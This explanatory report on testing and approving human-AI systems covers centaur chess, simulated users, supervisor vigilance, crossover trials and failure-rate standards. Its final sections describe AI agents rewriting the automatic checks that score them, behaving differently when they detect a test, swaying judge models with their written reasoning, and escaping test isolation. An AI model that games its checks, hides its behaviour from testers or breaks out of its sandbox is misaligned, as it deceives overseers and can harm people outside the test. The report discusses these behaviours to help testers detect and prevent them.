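Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, held the members of a team fixed and changed only who chose between them. Their chess team consisted of Maia, a program that imitates human players, and Leela, which learned by self-play. Whenever the two preferred different moves, a "manager" picked one. The score is the share of games won, with draws counting half, over 1,000 games against a third program:

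| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine | 0.48–0.50 |
| Team managed by a program trained on the team's own results | 0.54 |
| Team managed by a program that can simulate the opponent | 0.80 |

The chess engine at its strongest setting would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but it was a mediocre manager. The researchers suspect that it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, rather than Maia and Leela. The manager that scored 0.80 needed access to the opponent's program, so nobody could use it in a real game. In teams where Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither of the realistic managers did better than Leela alone.

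Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, varied the arrangement in a more practical task. In their simulation, a driverless vehicle has to cross a network of roads that may contain mines. A drone films the road ahead, someone classifies the road as clear or not clear, and someone chooses the next road. The AI classifies quickly, but its accuracy varies a lot between types of terrain. The human is slower and steadier. The arrangements for classifying included these:

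- Human and AI each take the terrain they have handled better in the past.
- The AI classifies, and the human must approve the result.
- The human classifies, and the AI overrules if it disagrees and is clearly more confident.
- The human classifies but can hand the decision to the AI.

Other arrangements covered the choice of road, for example by giving the human a veto. Singh and Szajnfarber tested the arrangements on maps that differed in size, terrain and density of mines, and recorded travel time, mines hit and classification errors. The teams' results did not always fall between the human-only and AI-only results. The arrangement, the environment and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects. Enlarging the map greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others, even when the density of mines and the confidence of both members stayed the same. A team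 chosen from tests on a small map could therefore be the wrong choice for a large one.

Simple rules stood in for the human operators, and they may not reflect how people behave. In one arrangement, the simulated operator grows more suspicious with every road classified as clear, until a mine turns up. A hospital supervisor who has watched many uneventful trips may instead grow less suspicious. Also, with enough simulated runs, even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant.

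### What a one-hour trial misses

Suppose the hospital robot fails once in 100 hours. Its supervisor catches 90% of failures in her first hour, but only 60% after twenty trouble-free hours. The rate of missed failures rises from

$$0.01\times 0.10=0.001\quad\text{to}\quad 0.01\times 0.40=0.004\ \text{per hour}$$

A one-hour trial understates the later risk fourfold, even if it measures her first hour perfectly.

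The chance of twenty hours passing without a failure is also high, at 0.99^20, or 82%. Even if every failure restored her full attention, about 82% of failures would still come after at least twenty hours without one. And if she kept catching 90% of failures until the twentieth hour, she would still miss an average of about 0.0035 an hour.

Natural failures occur in only about one trial hour in 100, so the tester has to stage them, for example by making the robot turn towards a padded wall. If he stages one every hour, the supervisor stays alert, and he measures only her alert catch rate. Testing her after twenty quiet hours takes about twenty hours of supervision per failure. With 20 supervisors and one such failure each, the trial takes 400 hours. If 12 of them catch the failure, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 36% to 81%, which is wide but excludes 90%. The tester can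 then multiply the robot's real failure rate by the share of staged failures the supervisors missed to estimate the rate of uncaught failures, provided the staged failures resemble the real ones.

### Programs that stand in for the partner

Trials with people are expensive, so developers often test with a simulated person first. Much of the research uses a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup.

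In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents trained without humans could play a cooperative cooking game with one. Self-play had produced excellent opponents in competitive games, where a human's mistake only helps the program, but in a cooperative game the same mistake hurts both players. In one of their examples, an agent picks the branch that yields 8 if its partner makes the best reply, but the partner replies differently and both get 1.

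The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and split the games into two sets. They trained a program on each set to imitate human play. One imitation served as the training partner for a new agent and the other as the test partner, so the agent wasn't tested with the partner it had trained with. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test partner. The agent trained with an imitation did better with the test partner than the self-play agents did.

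Their observations suggest why. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, it acted as if everyone would walk round the kitchen in one direction and kept bumping into people who went the other way.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model did best in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The simulation had exaggerated its advantage. The researchers think this is because real people learned to work around the self-play agents, for example by keeping out of their way, which the simulated partner couldn't do. A simulated partner that never changes can also make a team look better than it would be with a real person, as a simulated supervisor who never gets bored would.

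Partners also differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where a person might collect only tomatoes. An agent trained without human data added onions to the pot anyway and produced worthless mixed soup. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. Only the agent trained to handle several ways of sharing the work scored above the average for playing with an expert human.

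### Unit tests and average reward

An ordinary trial may never include a partner who causes the machine problems. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, first tried testing their Overcooked agents with real people, but people varied so much that useful results would have required a huge sample. They also considered a partner trained to make the agent fail. Without limits on its behaviour, such a partner could block the serving counter and prevent any agent from scoring.

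They borrowed unit testing from software engineering instead. A unit test puts the agent in one situation where the right behaviour is obvious to a human, then checks whether the agent does it within a time limit. They wrote three kinds:

- **Unusual states.** A finished soup is standing on a counter, and the agent should deliver it.
- **Unusual partners.** The partner insists on walking through the spot where the agent stands, and the agent should step aside.
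- **Unusual partners that the agent can recognise only from their history.** The partner has stopped playing, and the agent should take over its tasks.

Each test had several versions with small changes, such as a different starting position, because trained agents can react to details that shouldn't matter. None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests.

Knott and colleagues compared these scores with the average reward that agents earned with 20 simulated partners. One training method started games from situations that had occurred between human players. It raised the unit-test scores but left the average reward unchanged or lowered it, so a developer who looked only at reward would have rejected it. Training with a mixture of two kinds of simulated partner raised the reward but not the test scores. The 20 evaluation partners were the same mixture, so the reward may have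 risen because the agents had trained with similar partners. Both measures improved in other comparisons, such as training with several imitations of human players instead of one.

The unit tests also have limits. A hand-written planning program with almost no memory passed 75% of the tests meant to require memory, so an agent can evidently pass many of them without remembering what its partner did. The tests also leave out situations where several actions would be reasonable.

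For the hospital robot, a tester could write a unit test in which the supervisor takes over the controls and then gets called away. The robot should stop and wait, whoever the supervisor is.

### Checking a simulated person against real ones

*Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) notes that what a simulated person has to get right depends on the test. If the test measures missed failures, a simulated supervisor needs realistic attention, but her wording hardly matters. *ConvApparel* (2026) proposes three checks for simulated customers. The first compares statistics such as conversation length with those of real customers, and the second scores how human each conversation seems. The third, counterfactual validation, examines how the simulator reacts when the system behaves differently. This third check matters most for comparing two versions of a robot, because recordings made with the old version don't show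 how people will respond to the new one.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) checks whether assistants get the same ratings and results with simulated users as with real ones. In mathematics tutoring, for instance, the simulated student should get the final answer right when the real student does. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks the more basic requirement that simulated users follow their instructions. Simulated users can meet this requirement and still behave unlike real people, but if they reveal information too early, invent facts or end the conversation too soon, the agent faces a different task from the one intended.

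Researchers have now compared simulated and real users on τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles customer requests such as returns and flight changes. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. For each type of behaviour, they calculated

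$$\text{similarity}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

where M is how often the simulated users did something and H is how often people did. If 40% of people complained after an error but only 10% of simulated users did, the similarity would be 40. They averaged such scores with measures of whether agents succeeded equally often and whether users gave similar ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other.

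The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start and were rarely unsure, and when an agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else instead of objecting. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable language models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference a reader could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent.

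They then chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With participants from the United States, the average was 45.2%. The two averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of people. Some of the first gap is probably chance, because the researchers selected tasks the agent had failed five times out of five, and it would have succeeded at a few of them on a sixth try. This selection effect doesn't explain the second gap, though each level of difficulty had only three tasks.

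The average also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers predicted results less accurately for the second group.

Developers can make simulated users more varied. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds users who are impatient, go off topic or send unfinished messages. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users with 45 people in a simulated kitchen. The simulated users matched the people well on trust and on when they wanted to be interrupted, but spoke to the assistant much more often.

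Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study worked for about 40 minutes, so agreement over that time can't validate a simulated supervisor whose attention is supposed to fall after twenty hours. A tester would need recordings of real supervisors working for at least twenty hours, including some whose data didn't go into the simulator.

### Trials in which experience carries over

When real people test two versions of a machine, the simplest plan is to have everyone use both. Each person is then compared with herself, so differences in general ability between people don't affect the comparison. But what she learns from the first version can affect how she works with the second.

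A crossover design deals with part of this problem. Half the participants use version A first and the other half use version B first. If people simply improve with practice, both versions benefit equally and the comparison stays fair. The comparison becomes unfair when people carry over different habits from the two versions.

Suppose a new version of the robot sounds a warning before difficult turns. Supervisors who start with it catch 80% of failures, and those who start with the old version catch 70%, so the true difference is 10 points. People who have used the new version learn to wait for the warning, which costs them 20 points when they switch to the old one. People who have used the old version learn to watch closely, which gains them 10 points when they switch to the new one:

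| Order | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| New, then old | 80% | 50% |
| Old, then new | 70% | 90% |

The new version averages 85% and the old one 60%, so the crossover trial reports a difference of 25 points instead of 10. In general, if λ_A and λ_B are the effects that A and B have on the period after them, the trial estimates

$$(A-B)-\frac{\lambda_A-\lambda_B}{2}$$

Balancing the order removes the error only if the two effects are equal.

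A washout period is a break between the two conditions that lets the effects of the first fade. In drug trials, it gives the drug time to leave the body. A night's rest can remove a supervisor's tiredness, and a few weeks might weaken a habit. But she won't forget that the robot fails at glass doors, and she may need practice to regain a lost skill. A long break can also create a new difference between the conditions if she gets out of practice with both versions.

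Separate groups are necessary when the first condition teaches something lasting, or when the test depends on surprise, because a supervisor can meet her first failure only once. However, separate groups need 2/(1 − ρ) times as many people as a crossover trial for the same precision, where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores with the two versions. With a correlation of 0.6, that means 100 people instead of 20. Supervisors who work on the same ward may tell each other about the robot's weaknesses, so it can be better to assign each ward as a whole to one version.

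The Overcooked studies used different designs. Carroll and colleagues paired each person with only one type of agent, so nobody carried over habits from playing with another type. But everyone played the five kitchens in the same order, so differences between kitchens could partly reflect practice. In *CooT* (2025), each participant played with seven agents in each of three kitchens, after a warm-up game that didn't count. The warm-up teaches the controls, but someone who learns to step aside for an agent that doesn't give way may still do so with the next one.

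### A test matrix for the supervisor

Experience, the timing of failures and workload can each change how many failures a supervisor catches, and they can also act together. A tester can cross them in eight combinations. "New" might mean a supervisor in her first week with the robot and "experienced" one with six months behind her. An early failure comes in the first hour of the trial and a late one after twenty trouble-free hours. Under high workload, she watches three robots and answers the telephone. Here are made-up catch rates:

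| Supervisor | Failure | Normal workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Early | 90% | 85% |
| New | Late | 75% | 65% |
| Experienced | Early | 95% | 90% |
| Experienced | Late | 60% | 30% |

A tester who started from the top-left cell and changed one thing at a time would find that experience raises the catch rate by 5 points, a late failure lowers it by 15 and high workload lowers it by 5. Adding these up predicts a catch rate of 75% when all three change, but the table shows 30%. At one failure per 100 hours, a 30% catch rate means 0.007 missed failures an hour, seven times the rate for a new supervisor in a quiet first hour. The tester would also miss this by looking only at the average over all eight cells, which is 74%.

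A supervisor can't be both new and experienced, and each can be surprised for the first time only once, so the full matrix needs eight separate groups. With 20 people in each, the four late-failure groups alone would take 1,600 hours. The tester can save time by running a few people in every group and then adding more where the catch rate looks low. A simulated supervisor can help choose which groups to expand, but the final catch rates have to come from tests with people.

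Comparing the cells takes more than a count of accidents. Wojton and colleagues recommend measuring both the outcome and how the team members interact, including the person's workload, attention and understanding of the situation. In the hospital trial, the tester should record whether the supervisor was looking at the screen, when she noticed the failure and how long she took to stop the robot. If a visitor jumps out of the way before the supervisor reacts, the trip ends without an accident but still counts as a missed failure.

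## What a test result can support when a system is approved for use

Suppose the hospital's robot made 300 test trips without a fall and completed 94% of its trips against the most harmful learned attacker, and its supervisors caught most of the failures the tester staged. The hospital must decide whether the robot may carry medicines every day. That decision concerns future trips, so the hospital needs reasons to believe they will go like the tested ones.

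In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) divide the case for approving a system into claims, evidence and an argument that connects the two. They assessed how well 240 documented testing practices suit AI agents that help military commanders plan and coordinate operations. They conclude that the argument is the weak part. A test team can complete every required test without giving a good reason to expect the system to behave the same way in use.

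### Four premises

The hospital might want to claim that the robot falls on fewer than 1% of its trips. The tests support this if four things are true:

- The tested trips represent the trips that the robot will make.
- No real intruder will do more harm than the test adversaries did.
- The robot, its surroundings and its supervisors stay as they were during the tests.
- The failure rate that the tests support is below the hospital's limit.

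If the hospital is 95% sure of each of the four premises, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20% (4 × 5%).

We can calculate what a gap in the tested conditions costs. Let U be the upper bound on the failure rate in the conditions that the test covered, and let q be the share of real trips that take place in other conditions. If the robot might fail on every one of those trips, then

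$$p_{\text{use}}\le(1-q)\,U+q$$

If U is 1% and q is 2%, the bound on the failure rate is about 3%. More test trips under the same conditions would lower U but not q. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, the hospital would have to show that untested conditions arise on fewer than one trip in a million, or make the robot stop safely when it meets them.

The evidence for this premise is therefore a written range of operating conditions, records of how often each condition occurs, and a monitor that detects when the robot leaves the range. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues doubt that testers can get such records for advanced systems. They expect the probabilities of different situations to be unknown even without an adversary. Language-model agents add another difficulty because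 they choose which documents and tools to consult. As Richard and colleagues point out, part of an agent's input doesn't exist until the run is under way, so two tests of the same task can give it different information.

To support the premise about adversaries, the hospital needs the details of the attack search and a reason to think that real intruders have no more knowledge or resources than the test attackers. The test attackers must also target the whole system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user combined two language models and got unsafe outputs 43% of the time. Each model complied with less than 3% of such requests when attacked separately, so a tester who had examined only the separate models would have approved both.

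Supporting the premise that nothing changes requires the retesting triggers described earlier and a record of exactly what the tester examined, including the agent's memory. Richard and colleagues describe a change that a trigger based on software versions would miss. A system that tracks ships passes its picture of the area from one officer on watch to the next. The picture mixes the system's observations with its earlier inferences, and these inferences influence what it does later, so its behaviour changes while its version number stays the same.

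One remedy they describe is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly give it a sample of the live system's inputs. If the two respond differently, the live system's memory has changed its behaviour. This comparison is open-loop, so it can reveal a changed decision but not its consequences.

Supervisors need monitoring too, but their approval rate is a poor measure. Richard and colleagues note that this rate rises when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes a habit. They recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation, and why. The hospital could also keep staging occasional failures to see whether its supervisors still catch them.

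### Failure rates in safety standards

The last premise needs a limit to compare the measured rate with. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, collected approximate limits from several industries' safety standards. Each standard has several levels, and the more harm a failure could do, the stricter the level:

| Field | Strictest level | Least strict level with a limit |
|---|---|---|
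| Aircraft software | One failure in a billion hours | One in a thousand hours |
| Air traffic management | One in a billion hours | One in a thousand hours |
| Cars | One in 100 million hours | One in a million hours |
| General industrial equipment | One in 100 million hours | One in 100,000 hours |

These figures are rough guides. Lohn quotes the aircraft software standard's own warning that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error in the same way as that of a random hardware failure.

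In the car standard, the level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver can keep control. Suppose a failure could kill someone and the situation is common. If the driver can easily control the car, the failure falls under level B, with a limit of about one failure in 10 million hours. If control is difficult or impossible, the failure falls under level D, the strictest. A supervisor who stops paying attention can therefore make the chosen level wrong, as well as raise the accident rate.

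By the 3/n bound, 3,000 hours without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand hours. Showing that a system meets the strictest aviation level, one failure in a billion hours, would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one system. If the hospital's 300 trips took five minutes each, they add up to 25 hours, which supports only a claim that the rate is below 0.12 falls an hour, or about one every eight hours.

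Sparrow and colleagues describe how the military deals with the same problem for equipment that contains explosives. It typically requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a million or one in 10 million. Nobody can run enough tests to show this statistically, so approval relies on engineering analysis and other evidence as well as tests. Sparrow and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous systems. The approach is sound only if the analysis justifies the part of the claim that the tests can't establish.

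### From errors per image to failures per hour

Developers often report accuracy per image, while the standards limit failures per hour. Lohn converts one into the other. If a system processes n images an hour, gets a share e of them wrong, and every wrong answer counts as a failure, then

$$\text{failures per hour}=n\,e$$

Ten images a second is 36,000 an hour. Keeping to one failure in a thousand hours therefore requires an error rate e below 0.001/36,000, or about 2.8 in 100 million, which means an accuracy of 0.99999997. The least strict car level requires an error rate a thousand times lower. In 2020 the best classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, got more than 1% of images wrong even with five guesses at each. Lohn calculates that they would need more than ten hours between images to keep to one failure in a thousand hours.

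The average number of misclassified images is the number of images times the error rate, whether or not the errors are independent. But how often the whole system fails does depend on whether they are independent. Suppose a car's classifier processes 36,000 images an hour and gets 1% wrong, and the car brakes for no reason only after three errors in a row. If errors are independent, this happens about 36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 times an hour, or once in 28 hours. But successive images show nearly the same scene, so a classifier that misreads one will probably misread the next. If every error belongs to a run of 50, the 360 errors an hour form 7.2 runs, and the car brakes for no reason 7.2 times an hour, which is 200 times as often as with independent errors at the same accuracy.

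Dependence can also make the conversion too pessimistic. If a single wrong image is enough to make the car brake, a run of 50 wrong images may cause only one incident, but the formula counts 50. Braking also changes what the camera records next. A tester can avoid these problems by counting failures per hour of closed-loop driving.

Backup systems also need to fail independently of the systems they back up. Lohn notes that a designer may reach the strictest safety level for cars with two level-B components if they fail independently. If two obstacle detectors each miss one obstacle in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. If 1% of each detector's misses are obstacles that the other also misses for the same reason, both will miss about one obstacle in a million. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training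 are likely to fail in identical ways, so a second copy of the same neural network is a poor backup.

Lohn's figures date from 2020. The International Organization for Standardization has since published ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles that accompanies the car standard Lohn used. An approver should take the limit from the edition in force on the day of approval.

### What official and research guidance asks for

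The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises military test teams but doesn't bind them. A civilian counterpart that does bind manufacturers is the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, under which authorities approve fully automated vehicles. The table compares both with the two research papers:

| Guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves out or open |
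|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and colleagues | Instruments that show where in the decision process an error arose | How to tell when testing has covered enough situations |
| Department of Defense | Tests of each stage of a decision, of the whole system, and after the system enters service | Software that advises people but doesn't act physically |
| Richard and colleagues | Narrow claims about complete trajectories, with conditions under which the evidence expires | Whether human supervision works, and what failure rate is acceptable |
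| EU regulation | Scenario tests, a safety audit and reports from vehicles in use | How many hours of testing are enough |

The Department of Defense guidebook divides each decision into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. It warns that delay or noise at one stage can grow as it passes through the others. A component that works with ideal inputs can therefore fail when it receives a real sensor's output. The guidebook recommends testing each stage and then the complete system.

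Sparrow and colleagues explain why a test should also record what happens inside the system, using the example of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The vehicle might have classified her as a harmless object, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or detected the danger and left the response to the safety driver. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and a record of the collision alone doesn't distinguish between them. The paper appeared before the investigation ended, so none of these explanations had been confirmed.

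A structured analysis can also find problems that ordinary reviews miss. The guidebook describes a team that examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network before its flight tests. It had already gone through the required airworthiness and safety reviews. The team worked out which control actions could become dangerous if they came too early, too late, for too long or not at all. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the machine, and these led to 49 changes in the test procedures. It is not known how many of the issues would have caused an accident, but the reviews had evidently not covered timing and interaction closely enough.

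The US military also has a binding directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in the guidebook. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new search mode, that state needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves between operating states may require new tests of the whole system, because a small change in one transition can affect everything that follows. Operating states are the weapon's own modes, not the states of the world around it. The directive separately requires monitoring to detect when a change in the environment calls for more testing.

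The guidebook proposes certifying a system one task at a time. The hospital could approve its robot for the ground-floor corridor but not for the corridor with the stairs. Richard and colleagues similarly argue that evidence can support narrow claims about agents but not broad ones. They want testers to judge the whole trajectory, because an agent can reach the right result through an unsafe step. They also suggest a program that checks each high-consequence action against fixed rules before the agent carries it out. An approver can then rely on the rule for that action, even if the agent's other behaviour remains hard to predict. The rule must be precise, because a program can't check an instruction as vague as "keep patients safe".

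The EU regulation suggests an indicative limit on acceptable risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. By the 3/n bound, supporting the 10⁻⁷ limit through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years with 1,000 vehicles driving day and night. Most of the evidence before approval therefore has to come from the scenario tests, simulations and safety audit, and reports from use add to it afterwards.

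The regulation also relies on the manufacturer to describe the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Richard and colleagues think this method suits roads better than battlefields. A manufacturer can list weather, road types and speeds in advance, but an enemy will look for conditions that nobody listed. The same objection applies to a hospital robot facing a determined intruder.

Human supervision is the largest gap in the military guidance. Richard and colleagues leave it out because studying it requires experiments with people, and because people can learn how far to rely on a system only if its performance is stable. The Department of Defense says its measures for human-machine teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. An approval that depends on a supervisor catching errors therefore needs a separate trial of how well the supervisor catches them, such as the one with failures staged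 after twenty uneventful hours.

### Systems that act on their own test

A language-model agent may work on the same computer as the files that determine its score. Those files are then part of the state, and the agent's actions can change them, whereas a classifier cannot change the correct labels or the program that counts its errors.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and it passes the test if the program passes a set of automatic checks. The agent can repair the program or rewrite the checks so that they always succeed, and both give the same score. If the agent was trained with rewards based on such scores, it may have learned to look for ways to rewrite the checks.

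A tester who discovers cheating has to decide how to count it, and no rule suits every purpose. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30:

| How the tester counts cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 40/100 = 40% |
| Left out | 40/70 = 57% |
| As success | 70/100 = 70% |

Without cheating, the agent could have succeeded in between 40% and 70% of its attempts. The exact figure is unknown because nobody knows how it would have done in the 30 attempts where it cheated. Leaving those attempts out assumes that it would have succeeded in 57% of them, which is too high if the agent cheats mainly on tasks it can't do.

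The cautious way to score cheating depends on what the approver wants to conclude. If the approver wants to rely on the agent, cheating should count as failure, because an agent that falsifies its results is unreliable whatever its ability. Cheating should count as success when the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability, since the agent may be able to do everything its score suggests. The tester should choose the main scoring rule before the test and report the result under all three rules.

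An agent can undermine a test result without changing any files. If it behaves carefully when something reveals that it is being tested, and differently at other times, the tested episodes don't show how it behaves in use, and adding more episodes of the same kind won't help.

### Scoring and isolation

The scoring program, the correct answers and the logs should be on a separate computer that the agent can't read or change. The score should be based on what the agent did and the state it left behind, because the agent's own account may be false. In the repair task, the tester can run an untouched copy of the checks after the agent has finished.

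When a task has no automatic check, testers often ask another language model to judge the record, but the agent's account can influence this judge too. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's rate of false positives by up to 90%. They recommend using such judges to explore results and choose cases for closer inspection, but not for certification. A tester should also have people read a random sample of successful runs. If they find no cheating in 300 runs, the 3/n bound puts the share of successes that involve detectable cheating below 1%.

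Isolating a test protects people outside it. The worst outcome of testing a classifier is a wrong score, but an agent with a working internet connection can harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, agents under evaluation reached systems that were not part of the test. Richard and colleagues see the evaluation failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that month as a sign that testing still lacks engineering standards.

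Showing that a failure rate is low takes many runs, and each run gives the agent another chance to escape its isolation. If the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping in each of 3,000 independent runs, it has a 26% chance of escaping at least once. The tester should therefore try to break the isolation before running the agent in it, and stop all runs at the first sign of a breach. The runs also need to be isolated from each other, because if agents can exchange files between runs, the runs are no longer independent and the 3/n bound doesn't apply.

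Isolating an agent from real services makes a test less realistic. A tester can record the replies of websites and other services during one run and replay them in later runs without contacting the real services. But the recording has no reply to a request that the agent didn't make in the first run, and an agent that chooses differently will soon make such a request. Simulated services can answer new requests, but the agent may detect the simulation.

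If an agent behaves well in tests without an internet connection, the results support approving it only for use under the same restrictions, because they don't show how it would behave with a connection. An operator who wants to add a connection later can start with a few permitted websites, check every request the agent sends, and widen access as evidence of good behavior accumulates.
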